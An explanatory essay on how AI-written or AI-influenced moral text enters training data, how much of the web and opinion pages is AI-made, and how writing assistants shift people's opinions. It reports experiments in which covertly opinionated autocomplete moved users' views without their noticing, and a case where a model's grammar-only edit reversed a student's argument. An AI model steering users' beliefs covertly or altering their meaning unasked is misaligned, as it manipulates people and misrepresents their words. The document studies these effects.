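# AI-shaped moral writing as training data for later AI models

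## How moral writing becomes training data and returns to readers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns what is likely from an enormous amount of writing. A good part of this is moral text, meaning writing that states, argues for or presupposes a view about what is right, wrong, good or fair. Examples include sermons, court judgments and forum threads about who should pay for a wedding. Chatbots built on these models now answer moral questions for a very large number of people. People publish some of the answers, sometimes after editing them, and the companies that build the next models collect published writing to train them on.

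Moral opinions can pass from people into a model, then to its readers, and then into a later model. Researchers have asked whether this cycle reduces the variety of moral views, shifts the typical view, or makes a dominant view harder to revise. The effects depend largely on the individual steps, because a view can disappear or become more prominent at each one.

### How a model comes by its opinions

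Developers begin with pretraining. They split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and train a model to predict each token from the ones before it. They adjust the model's internal settings so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In symbols, they reduce the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over all positions $t$. A simplified case shows how this affects opinions. If 70 of every 100 passages that begin "a daughter owes her father" go on to say that she owes him care, and 30 say that she owes him only what she wishes to give, the model predicts best when it gives those continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A pretrained model therefore reproduces opinions in proportion to how often they appear in the collected text, which may be quite different from how many people hold them.

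Most of the text comes from the web. A main source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. Developers add digitised books, computer code and other chosen material. The company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The mixture of sources varies between models and between stages of training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a planned mixture of 69.91% web pages and 0.66% books for the opening stage, and 25.81% web pages and 3.74% books for the next, much shorter stage. The small research models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) learned from 40.2% filtered web text, 11.9% posts from the discussion site Reddit, 8.1% books and 6.0% Wikipedia. Given figures like these, arguments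 about filial duty probably reach a model more often through comment threads than through treatises.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that the way training data is collected favours some voices over others. OpenAI filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3 with a classifier that favoured pages resembling those that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Some older people who write against ageism prefer blogs to the big social sites, and a crawler is less likely to find a blog that few other pages link to.

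After pretraining, a model will continue a bigoted rant as readily as a kind letter. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, teaches it how to answer and which answers to prefer. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They then use preference training, in which the model is given pairs of answers, one marked as better, and adjusted to make that answer more likely.

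In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' opinions changed during training. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on one of two popular data sets and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of the relevant material sampled from it is neutral. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by a model, and 67% of the relevant material sampled from it is supportive. The models' answers shifted toward the most common stance in their training data. On immigration, a small Llama 3 model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral reply after training on WildChat, with most of the change in the first tenth of training, and 15 points more likely to give a supportive reply when trained on Alpaca instead. Later preference training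 on standard data changed the models' stances little, apparently because the better and worse answers in each pair tend to take the same stance and differ in tone or length. When the researchers built pairs whose answers took different stances, some training methods changed the model's stance substantially.

An earlier model wrote the answers in both WildChat and Alpaca. As a result, one company's habit of neutrality became a trait of another company's model, though nobody compiled either dataset to teach a view of immigration.

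Post-training can also exaggerate the opinions in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers, and mixed the groups' answers in eleven proportions. Models trained on an uneven mixture leaned disproportionately towards the larger group. When 70% of the examples came from one group, for instance, the model typically sided with that group more than 70% of the time. This held for questions that the training data covered. On other questions the lean was smaller, and having the models reason before they answered brought their answers close to the proportions in the data.

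### One answer and where it goes

In an invented example, Marta asks a chatbot whether she has a duty to give up her job in another city and move in with her father, who is 84 and can no longer live alone. The model's pretraining text contains many answers, from traditions that would have her go at once to philosophers who hold that grown children owe their parents no more than friends owe each other. But post-training has made one kind of reply far more probable than the others, and Marta gets it. She reads that she clearly loves her father, doesn't need to sacrifice her own life to prove it, and should talk to her brother and look into paid care.

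Marta finds this sensible. She cuts the opening, adds a sentence about her brother, and posts the result under her own name on a forum for carers. The post is synthetic text, which means text generated by a language model, whether or not a person edited it, but no reader of the forum can tell. Some weeks later a crawler copies the page. A developer's software removes duplicates and scores the rest for quality, and it may well discard Marta's post. If the post survives, it joins the pretraining mixture of a new model. A man in another country asks that model about his mother, receives a reply very slightly influenced by Marta's sentences, and posts it too. This completes one generation, in which a model trains on text and then produces text for the next model to train on.

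A 400-token post makes up about one part in sixty billion of a corpus the size of Beam's, too little to change any model's view of filial duty. Thousands of people like Marta could have an effect if they ask similar questions, receive similar replies and post them in the same year. Recent posts reach new models fairly quickly. *Motif 3*, a technical report from August 2026, describes a pretraining corpus with web documents and synthetic examples collected as late as March of that year.

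Outsiders would find it nearly impossible to trace a post along this path. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against a fixed list of requirements and found that only three adequately documented which domains the pretraining text came from. None of the three was among the 27 models whose developers publish the finished model but little of what went into it.

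Marta's exchange might also reach a later model without a crawler if someone collected the conversation itself, as WildChat's compilers did with other people's conversations. Distillation is an even more direct route, in which developers have a large "teacher" model answer questions and train a smaller "student" model on the answers. Liu and colleagues gave teacher models a lean towards one group's opinions, then had them answer only word puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. Students trained on those answers took on some of this lean, for every student model and type of question they tried. A synthetic data set could therefore still influence a student's moral views after a developer had removed all the moral text from it.

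### The retraining loop and the human–model loop

The path from Marta's post to the next model is a retraining loop, in which a model's output enters the data used to train later models. In the wider human–model loop, models change what people think and write, and models then learn from their writing. Suppose Marta had posted nothing, but the reply had persuaded her, and six months later she wrote to the forum entirely in her own words. The chatbot would have shaped her post, but even a perfect detector of synthetic text would not flag it, because the post would contain none.

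Most of this wider loop can run without retraining. If every developer stopped training models tomorrow, people would still absorb the replies of existing chatbots and repeat them to each other, and chatbots that search the web would still work recent posts into their answers.

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, chiefly in systems that recommend videos, products or routes. Users' choices become training data, and the trained system influences the next choices. The authors also explain that few studies capture the whole cycle because researchers would need to know what the system suggested, how people reacted, and when and on what data the company retrained it, and companies rarely release such records.

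Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, give the most developed account of the social side for language. They describe recursive semantic normalization, in which people and institutions repeatedly adopt, reuse and keep machine-generated formulations, changing which ways of putting things count as normal. Later speakers then draw on this changed stock of expressions. The process can happen without retraining, but retraining adds another loop when the changed language enters a training corpus.

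Their model separates what a machine proposes from what people select, how often they adopt it and how long it stays in circulation. Replies that nobody reads have no effect, however many there are, and neither does wording that people would have used anyway. Any estimate of the machine's effect therefore needs a baseline of what the language would have been without machine text. Institutions have more influence than individuals because the wording they adopt lasts. If a carers' charity prints Marta's phrase about not sacrificing her own life in its leaflet, and social workers later copy it into an assessment form, the phrase has gone from common to expected, and a family that disagrees may have to explain itself. By then nobody remembers where the phrase came from. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this provenance laundering: readers trust the phrase as much as they trust the charity or Marta,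 without asking how far they should trust the AI model.

They also argue that small effects add up, and simple arithmetic supports this. If a fraction $u$ of what circulates in each period comes from a fixed machine repertoire and the rest repeats what circulated before, the distance to the repertoire after $t$ periods is $(1-u)^t$ of the original distance. With $u$ at 5%, about 64% of the distance is gone after twenty periods. The result depends heavily on the assumption that people only repeat what circulates. If another 5% in each period came from writers who kept to the original range of views regardless of what was circulating, the movement would stop halfway to the repertoire.

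Liapis and Panagopoulos accept that print, dictionaries and schooling standardised language long ago, but they see something new in a machine that composes fresh wording at the moment a person is looking for words. Because a handful of models do this for millions of people, the wording those people borrow shifts their language in the same direction. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this last point in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*. They had six chatbots from American, French and Chinese developers rate how wrong the conduct in 90 short scenarios was, and the chatbots' moral profiles were mostly similar. Across the models, unfairness drew the harshest ratings, averaging 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 4, and disloyalty the mildest, at 1.50. Switching chatbots may therefore bring Marta less variety than she expects, although the study had no human raters and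 so cannot show that the models agree more than people do.

The theory is about language, and its weakest part is the step from language to moral opinion. People can share a phrase such as "healthy boundaries" and disagree completely about what it permits. Liapis and Panagopoulos say that there is substantial evidence for the spread of single words, that the evidence on how arguments are framed comes mostly from single-session experiments, and that there is no evidence yet for changes in concepts.

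### Narrowing, drift and lock-in

Narrowing is a fall in the number or spread of moral views that people or models express. Suppose five people write about what Marta owes her father, and a reader scores each piece from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything). The scores are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. A generation later, they are 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The views vary less, but the average is still 5, so opinion has not shifted. Nor has it become fixed, if a good new argument would still change the writers' minds.

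Drift is a shift in the average or typical view. If the scores had gone from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the writers would disagree with each other as much as before and could be just as open to argument, but they would all ask more of Marta.

Lock-in occurs when a dominant view resists change even when there is good reason to revise it. Imagine a country where eight writers in ten have long held that a good child never places a parent in a care home. Sound studies then show that people with advanced dementia suffer less in well-run homes, but a generation later eight writers in ten still hold the same view. The variety of views has not fallen, but the view is locked in because the average has not moved in response to the studies. If the studies had favoured care at home, the same steady majority would not have been a concern. A count of opinions therefore cannot reveal lock-in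 unless someone also identifies a reason for revision and checks whether opinion responds to it.

These changes may well occur together in practice. Model collapse, the degradation of models trained over generations on model output, removes rare content and so narrows the range of what the models produce. In some mathematical models of belief, a group locks in a view because its members keep counting each other's confidence as new evidence.

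### From "value lock" to the present question

Bender and colleagues raised this worry in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They warned of "value-lock", the risk that technology built on language models could fix older, less inclusive views in place. Social movements work partly by changing language. As Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and promptly, and they wrote or revised articles about earlier cases. A model trained on the older text would miss this reframing. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large corporations could afford to retrain models often enough to keep up, but thought fine-tuning on carefully chosen data might help. They also noted that biased model output would reach both human readers and the training sets of future models.

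Weidinger and colleagues (2021) argued in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that a model could preserve the norms of one community at one time, borrowing the phrase "frozen moments" from the theorist Donna Haraway. Developers would therefore have to keep updating the model with broader and newer text. The paper also described a feedback loop in which models perpetuate certain norms, people adopt them in their own language, and the norms become more prominent in future training data. Weidinger and colleagues predicted this loop but did not measure it.

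One danger raised in the 2021 argument, that a model would be stuck in the language of years ago, is smaller than it seemed, because developers now train new models on recent text, as the *Motif 3* corpus illustrates. But the proposed remedy was newer writing, which is also where the synthetic text is found. A corpus from 2026 includes changes in moral thought that a 2019 corpus leaves out, but it also includes an unknown quantity of chatbot advice that people have passed on as their own. How serious that is depends first on how much recent moral writing was written by or with a model.

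## How much moral and political writing is produced with AI

Nobody seems to have measured how much moral writing specifically is produced with AI. The closest measurements cover the whole web and a few genres in which people argue about right and wrong. By August 2026, about a quarter of web pages contained some AI-written or AI-edited text. The shares in newspaper opinion pages and parliamentary documents were mostly lower, but rising quickly. Nearly all these figures depend on AI-text detectors, programs that estimate from the wording alone whether AI was used to write or edit a text.

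### How detectors go wrong

Most detectors learn to tell human from AI writing by finding patterns of wording in labelled examples. Others, such as the open-source Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Both kinds can flag human writing as AI (a false positive) or fail to flag AI writing (a miss).

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught almost everything that models wrote from a short prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% of passages when the models first read five passages by a particular author and then imitated the style. Free, open-source detectors can be far worse, misclassifying up to 78% of human text according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025),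 a research brief from the University of Chicago.

Even a modest false-positive rate can greatly inflate a count of AI text when such text is rare. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Suppose 100 essays out of 10,000 are AI-written. The detector flags 95 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 human essays. A researcher who used the flagged share as the estimate would report 5.9% instead of 1%, and most of the flagged essays would be human work. If half the essays were AI-written, the same detector would flag 4,750 AI-written essays and 250 human ones, and the reported share would be 50%, which is correct.

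Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. Let $r$ be the flagged share, $f$ the false-positive rate and $s$ the proportion of AI text that the detector catches. The true share is then

$$\frac{r-f}{s-f},$$

which in the first example gives $(0.059-0.05)/(0.95-0.05)=0.01$. To find $f$, researchers usually run the detector on text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Finding $s$ is harder, because it takes a sample of published AI text that someone has reliably labelled, and people rarely say when they have used a model.

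### The web as a whole

In the largest count, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran Open Pangram, a free detector related to the commercial Pangram, on every page and Binoculars on the pages containing English, then corrected for false positives and false negatives. They estimate that 24% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained AI-written or AI-edited text. The estimate was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English.

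The corrections for detector error are large. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. In benchmark tests, it detected about 72% of fully AI-written English text but 36% of AI text in other languages, so the non-English estimate is much less reliable.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found a much lower share using the same archive and the same free detector. The detector flagged 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. The study did not correct for detector errors, but these alone don't explain the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and if it caught 72% of AI text, the corrected share would be about 13%. The two teams also set different thresholds for calling a page AI-written,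 and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text. These choices probably account for much of the difference, though nobody has reconciled the two figures. A tenth and a third are therefore both defensible estimates for the English-language web in mid-2026.

Estimates for new writing are closer together. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language sites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They classified about 35% of the newest sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted using Pangram, which made no errors on passages over 50 words in their own small test. Bestvater and colleagues also found 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of their pages had a date. A corpus built from recent pages will therefore contain a higher proportion of AI text than one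 built from the whole archive.

AI text is also more common on less-linked sites and on .com addresses. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the bottom group, which is made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses, 14.6% on .org addresses, which many charities and churches use, and about 6% on American university and government addresses.

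### Opinion pages, parliaments and Wikipedia

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. They also ran it on 44,803 opinion pieces that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between August 2022 and September 2025, more than half of them about politics and government. The flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. By the summer of 2025 it was 4.56%, compared with 0.71% for news articles in the same papers.

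False positives can't explain the rise. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. At that rate, only three or four of the roughly 156 pieces it flagged in the summer of 2025 would be mistakes. Pangram classified most of the flagged pieces as a mixture of human and AI passages, but its results don't show whether the model supplied the argument or edited the prose. Politicians, executives and scientists writing as guests used AI most, while veteran columnists hardly used it.

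A year later, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026), an analysis for the news site Semafor, covered 310 guest columns that the same three papers had run over the previous month. Pangram rated ten of them at least 80% AI and another 40 partly AI-generated, so 16% had some AI text. Russell and colleagues' figure of 4.56% includes staff columnists, who rarely use AI, so the two figures don't establish a fourfold rise.

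Some of the AI text in newspapers is moral advice of the kind Marta asked for. Russell and colleagues found AI-written replies in the advice column *Dear Annie*. In the *Washington Post*, a partly AI-written reply suggested that a lonely reader with family troubles find one relative to turn to for support.

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) examined 4,209 written statements to the British parliament from January 2021 to April 2026 and 13,565 motions by Swedish members of parliament from autumn 2021 to April 2026. They trained a classifier on older parliamentary texts and on new versions that Gemini and GPT models wrote from summaries. When applied to whole texts from the latest period, it flagged 2.1% of the British ones and 6.5% of the Swedish ones as AI-generated. It wrongly flagged only one text from each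 country's earliest period, before ChatGPT.

When paragraphs were classified separately, 15% of texts in Britain and 9% in Sweden had at least one flagged paragraph, up from 2.4% and 1.0% before ChatGPT. The British share had already risen to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year. If 3.5% is taken as the false-positive rate, the increase is still about 12 percentage points. None of the texts disclosed AI use.

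Suvanto and colleagues studied written motions and deliberately left out transcribed speeches, partly because transcripts keep traces of spontaneous talk that models seldom imitate well. The result for motions can't be used to estimate AI use in speeches, since a member may read out an AI-written script, depart from it or speak without one.

The figures for encyclopedias are older. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) ran GPTZero and Binoculars on articles created in August 2024, then subtracted the share that each tool flagged among articles from before March 2022. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, summarizes the GPTZero result as showing that over 5% of new English articles may be AI-generated. The subtraction makes the estimate a lower bound. For Binoculars, it may remove too much, because that tool tends to flag text its underlying models were trained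 on, which includes Wikipedia. Counts of new articles also leave out edits to existing ones, where most disputes over how to describe abortion or euthanasia would take place.

### Forums, sermons and advice without a trace

*Machines in the Crowd?* also cites an earlier estimate that about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI-generated. That figure covers Reddit in general, and the share in forums devoted to moral disputes could be well above or below it. Short comments are also hard to classify. When Dolezal and colleagues tested Binoculars on texts of one to ten words, it correctly flagged 62% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 35% of the human ones. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters for this reason, and they scored a long comment thread as a single document. Much everyday moral argument takes place in replies of two or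 three sentences, which no detector can reliably classify one at a time.

The best figures for sermons come from surveys of pastors. In a 2026 survey by the research firm Barna Group, 24% of American pastors said they used AI to write or edit sermons, half said they used it for brainstorming, and 36% for biblical or theological research (The Washington Times, 2026). These are shares of pastors, not sermons, so a pastor who once asked a chatbot to shorten a paragraph counts the same as one who has it write every week's sermon. There seems to be no published count of sermons written with AI, and many sermons never appear in writing.

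The survey does pick up AI influence that a detector would miss. Suppose a pastor asks a chatbot what to preach about forgiveness, takes its suggestion that forgiving someone doesn't require trusting them again, and writes the whole sermon by hand. Like the post Marta might have written in her own words, the sermon contains no synthetic text. Another pastor might reach the same thought alone and write the same words, and any detector would have to give both sermons the same score. Better detectors can't solve this. Watermarks, the hidden statistical marks that developers can build into a model's output, can't either, because the pastor's own sentences carry none.

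People may also pick up a model's style along with its ideas, which would cause the opposite error. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as frequent on recent web pages as in 2023, and that the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. AI-written pages presumably account for much of the increase. But if people are learning to write this way too, detectors will flag more human writing than they did in 2021, and a false-positive rate measured on old text will be too low.

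Sermons, speeches as delivered and short forum arguments therefore still have the weakest figures of the moral genres. Counts of published text can't measure how often people adopt views from a chatbot and then express them in their own words.

### From published text to training text

The 24% estimate is for pages in an archive, and the share of AI text in data drawn from that archive to train a model could be quite different. A page with one AI-edited paragraph counts the same as a page written entirely by AI, so the share of words is probably lower than the share of pages. A crawler also misses pages behind a login and sites that block it, including many large social media platforms. Developers can mix older pages with recent ones, which lowers the share. If half of a corpus came from before 2022 and half from the August 2026 crawl, about 12% of its pages would contain AI text.

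Next, developers remove duplicates. The software compares wording, not opinions, so it removes copies of a stock AI article posted on 500 sites but few of 500 replies that give Marta the same advice in different words. A moral view can therefore remain as over-represented as it was before.

Quality filters could raise or lower the share of AI text. Fluent, well-organised AI prose may score better than a person's rambling post. But a filter that favours widely linked sites, much as GPT-3's did, would tend to keep the parts of the web with less AI text. In Visokay and colleagues' ranking, the AI share was 11.6% in the best-linked group of sites and 27.5% in the least-linked group.

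Developers also add synthetic text on purpose. They have models rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, or write textbook passages, exercises and worked solutions. Suppose web text makes up 70% of a corpus, 12% of that web text is synthetic, and the developer adds model-written material that makes up another 10% of the corpus. Synthetic text is then 18.4% of the corpus, with 8.4 percentage points from the web and 10 from the developer. Even a perfect filter for AI-written web pages would remove less than half of this synthetic text.

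Recent technical reports disclose some of the figures needed for this calculation, such as the share of web pages in A.X K2's planned mixture. But Islam and Zaman found that few developers adequately document which domains their pretraining text came from. Without that information, an outsider cannot work out how much AI text a model learned from, let alone how much of it was moral text.

Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect pretraining but probably not post-training, for which developers mostly use newly generated data or data from environments in which the model practises tasks. This does little to reduce the concern about moral opinion, because newly generated data is often synthetic itself, like the answers in WildChat and Alpaca. All the answers used in post-training can be synthetic, regardless of how much AI text is on the web.

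## How writing assistants change the opinions people express

Researchers have studied how writing assistants affect the opinions people express by giving some people an assistant, having others write alone, and comparing what the two groups write. Some experiments also compare what the groups believe afterwards.

An expressed opinion is the view a reader finds in a text. Later models train on it whether or not the person who signed the text believes it. A held opinion is the view the person reports when asked directly. If it changes, the person may write differently from then on, even without an assistant. The choice of assistant also affects what a study can show. Some researchers secretly instructed the model to argue for one side, which can show that influence is possible. Other researchers used an ordinary assistant, which is closer to what people have in their email and word processors.

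### Assistants with instructions to take a side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on a public issue. The researchers had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that suggested the next words whenever they paused and had been instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unassisted writers. The assistant changed what people wrote more than what they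 thought, with an effect of about half a standard deviation on the posts and about a fifth on the survey answers.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on more contentious questions, with 2,582 participants. In the first, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which had been instructed to favour testing, and could press tab to accept them. Another group read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

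On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote unaided, a little under an eighth of the four-point distance from a firm no to a firm yes. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. If the arguments alone were responsible, the list should have worked about as well. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the autocomplete's influence comes from people building the model's viewpoint into their own writing. But people read the list before they wrote and saw the suggestions while they wrote, so timing could also explain some of the difference.

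About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. They are unlikely to have agreed with the model all along, and if anything probably started out further from its position, because people who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and some weeks later had each of them write about one of the four issues. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the issue. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant typing "In my view," and the model suggesting an ending to the sentence, that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates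 the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the position it suggested, and people who wrote without it did not. Roughly three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

The death penalty and felon voting rights are moral issues, so this is fairly direct evidence that an assistant can change people's moral opinions as well as their moral writing. However, the evidence comes from an assistant with a hidden agenda.

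### How a suggestion becomes a person's own argument

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied the writing process to find out why an assistant's suggestions influence even people who reject all of them. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session and pausing to ask what the person had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

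A person writing without an assistant usually reads the question, searches memory for something relevant and then puts it into words. An autocomplete suggestion appears a second or two into a pause, when the writer would otherwise be searching. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

The writer then decides whether to keep the suggestion. Most participants kept text that they broadly agreed with, and some kept anything that didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Writers then made the text their own by changing a few words, adding an experience or explaining why the point was true, but they usually kept the model's framing. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, in which people mostly judge and extend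 a model's suggestions instead of starting from their own ideas.

Suppose Marta begins a post about what she owes her father, and the writing assistant suggests a sentence about exhausted carers. She agrees that carers get exhausted, so she keeps the sentence and adds a story about a friend. She believes everything in the finished post, but it is about exhaustion, and without the suggestion she might have written about gratitude.

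A writing assistant can influence what people write about even when they disagree with its suggestions. Two participants who disliked a suggestion argued against it, and so ended up writing about the topic it raised. Participants generally felt in control because they could delete whatever they wanted, but they couldn't control which ideas the model suggested.

In the logs, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or bullying, had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it compared with people who saw none. Counting only text they had typed themselves, they had 1.65 times the odds. These numbers probably overstate the model's influence, because it continues what a person has begun, so someone who starts writing about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable. People with the critical assistant wrote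 more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unassisted writers did, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about connections across the world. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone.

None of this explains why the opinions people hold also change. Sterling Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible reasons. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, they may infer their views from it, or the model's arguments may come to mind more easily. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

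### What ordinary assistants do

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, used ordinary models that were not told to favour a side. In their main study, 1,501 British writers each received three political propositions from a pool of 100 on subjects such as immigration, climate policy and compulsory vaccination. They rated their agreement with each proposition from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes without knowing who or what had written them.

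The writers edited only 23% of the model's paragraphs, and most of the edits were small. In 63% of cases they preferred the model's paragraph to their own for explaining their opinion to someone. This can't have been to save effort, since they had already written their own. In about half of these cases the writer said the model's version reflected their opinion better.

Readers, however, rated the same people as more extreme in their political opinions when they used AI (by 4.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100), more confident (by 7.4) and less open to changing their minds (by 0.7). The writers seemed to express less anger (down 3.2 points) and disgust (down 3.1), but more hope (up 8.9). The biggest change was in how informative the paragraphs seemed, which rose 22.7 points. These figures take account of the writers' edits and exclude the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own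 paragraph, so they describe text that people would plausibly have published.

Anger and disgust are common signs that a writer thinks something is wrong rather than just unwise. A corpus with many AI-assisted paragraphs might therefore contain firmer moral conclusions but less of the feeling that usually goes with them.

Readers' ratings also varied less across the assisted paragraphs on 22 of the 29 attributes. The standard deviation of perceived confidence, for example, fell from 24.1 to 20.5. People therefore came across as more alike on these attributes, but their positions may not have converged, because if people on both sides of an issue sound more extreme, their expressed positions move further apart.

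The changes were smaller when the model had more input from the writer. Averaged over the 20 attributes that readers rated from 0 to 100, the change was 10.2 points when the model had only the writer's agreement score, and still 4.5 points when it rewrote the writer's own paragraph.

A smaller experiment suggests that writing assistants may instead make the opinions people express less extreme. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Extensive use of the model was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that took neither side. However, participants chose how much to use the model, and only 27 used it extensively. People with no strong view may have been more willing to let a model write for them.

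The two results may be compatible. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the model was always told the writer's position, whereas these participants could give it only the question. A model may argue forcefully for a position it is given but stay neutral when it isn't given one. If Marta tells a chatbot that she has decided to move in with her father and wants to explain why, she may get a stronger case than she would have made herself. If she asks it to write about whether children owe their parents care, without giving her view, she may get both sides and no answer. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

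Abdulhai and colleagues also found that models changed the meaning of essays when editing them, a use that seems safer because the person has already done the thinking. They took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision, and had three models revise the same first drafts. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and all in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. The students' changes were slight and went in various directions. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America is not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

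Ordinary assistants also don't affect everyone equally. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and then write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favour either culture. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

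Agarwal and colleagues found that the average similarity between an Indian and an American essay, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.48 when both writers worked alone and 0.54 when both used the assistant. Most of the increase came from changes in the Indian essays. Assisted Indian essays moved towards unassisted American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, while assisted American essays moved towards unassisted Indian ones by 0.12. The effect also appeared in the emails, which mention no food or festivals. A simple program that guessed the writer's country from the email was right 83% of the time without AI and 60% with it, close to the 55% it would have scored by always guessing India. The 60% figure is rough because there were only 65 assisted emails.

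The researchers didn't ask for moral opinions, but some of what disappeared from the assisted writing was close to a moral opinion. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without assistance described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. An assisted participant described lights, sweets, new clothes and "happiness and warmth". The second account is also true, but it leaves out the idea that the festival is something owed to a god.

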